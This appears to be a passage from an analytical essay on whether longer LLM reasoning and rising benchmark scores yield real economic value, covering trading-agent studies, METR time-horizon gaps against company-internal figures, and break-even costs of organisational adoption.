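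Low reasoning increased the estimated return in six comparisons and reduced it in three, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. The largest gain was 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, with a 95% interval from a loss of 7.2 to a gain of 19.6.

Reasoning may still have been useful despite these results, because one year of trading is too short to detect the size of gain that Chen and Wang cared about. They decided in advance that 0.25 basis points a day, or about 0.6% a year, would be worthwhile, but even their most precise comparison had a margin of error of about 4.3 basis points, 17 times as large. An investor would have the same difficulty detecting such a gain.

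The nine comparisons also differ widely in how much the models reasoned. The published totals work out to about 90 reasoning tokens per request for GPT at the low setting, and an average of about 22,000 for DeepSeek across its three reasoning levels. GPT's results therefore provide almost no evidence about long chains of thought.

The DeepSeek results are more informative because Chen and Wang repeated the test three times on 48 of the dates and also tried the high and maximum reasoning levels. With anonymous news, low reasoning reduced returns by 9 basis points a day compared with no reasoning, with an interval from 1.8 to 16.2, and all three repetitions showed a loss. Maximum reasoning did not reliably beat no reasoning with any kind of information. The tokens were cheap, at $415 for all 32,352 requests in the study, but the extra thinking changed which stocks the fund chose without improving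 the choices, perhaps because the inputs contained too little information about future prices for longer thinking to help.

More reasoning effort did not reliably lead to profit in other trading tests either. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), where agents design trading strategies, six of nine models did best at an effort setting below their highest. Of 38 combinations of model and effort, only GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort beat the market, returning 18.4% against the market's 17.1%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that no agent earned a significant return beyond what its market exposure explained, and that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent.

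*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed agents that managed real capital for six months. Decision quality was indistinguishable across frontier models. Results depended more on the software around the model, such as how it set borrowing levels. A two-line rule for closing positions beat every exit policy based on the agents' judgment. Such a business would do better to spend money on improving its rules than on longer reasoning.

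Trading is an unusually hard test because a trader has to do better than competitors who can buy the same models, while an agent that prepares invoices only has to prepare them correctly. The trading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary office work, but they show that a model can reason for longer and act differently without producing anything a customer would pay for.

### Benchmark tasks and paid work

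In most paid work, success is harder to define than on a benchmark but easier to recognise than in trading. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models kept improving exponentially on some of the work but were weaker where it required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, much as a METR employee would, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

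At a success rate of zero, no price cut would help the employer in the break-even example. The usual remedy of making many attempts and keeping the best would also fail, and someone would have to read them all.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete in OpenAI's and Google's own work with the length that METR's trend implies for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the benchmark trend with a delay, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October,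 so the delay may be getting longer.

Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which estimates METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index rather than using METR's own measurements. The companies and METR also define tasks and success differently. Still, a 33-fold gap is much larger than the 2.3-fold error ErnestScribbler considers, and it is consistent with Hong's trial at Epoch AI, in which no model met the standard expected of an employee.

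A small gain may lift an agent's benchmark score to 92%, above a company's break-even rate of 90.5%, but the agent may still succeed on only 70% of the company's own tasks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appeared highly accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

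### How fast organisations change

Even an agent that passes the threshold on real work may take years to change how people do that work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability.

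Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish safety. If discovery took three years out of twelve, finding every drug instantly would still leave nine years. They also ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

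The break-even calculation can include organisational costs. Suppose a company must spend $50,000 on new software, training and procedures before an agent can take over the $100 task. At a 92% success rate, it saves $15 per task and needs about 3,300 tasks to recover the money. At 95%, it saves $45 and needs about 1,100. If the company does 1,000 of these tasks a year, that takes more than three years at 92% and about one year at 95%. Few managers would start the project at 92%, even though the agent is already cheaper per task, but they could decide differently at 95%. Organisational limits therefore delay automation, but small gains in score still matter.

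Companies will also have different costs of change, so they will adopt automation at different times even for the same kind of task. This agrees with the view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The argument is weaker for work that doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic didn't have to reorganise an industry to find the weakness in HAWK, and the designers responded within a day. AI companies themselves should have some of the lowest barriers, since their staff know the models well and much of their work is code that a program can test. Yet METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had only roughly doubled, much less than the growth in time horizons might suggest. Outsiders can't tell what held it back. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),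 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
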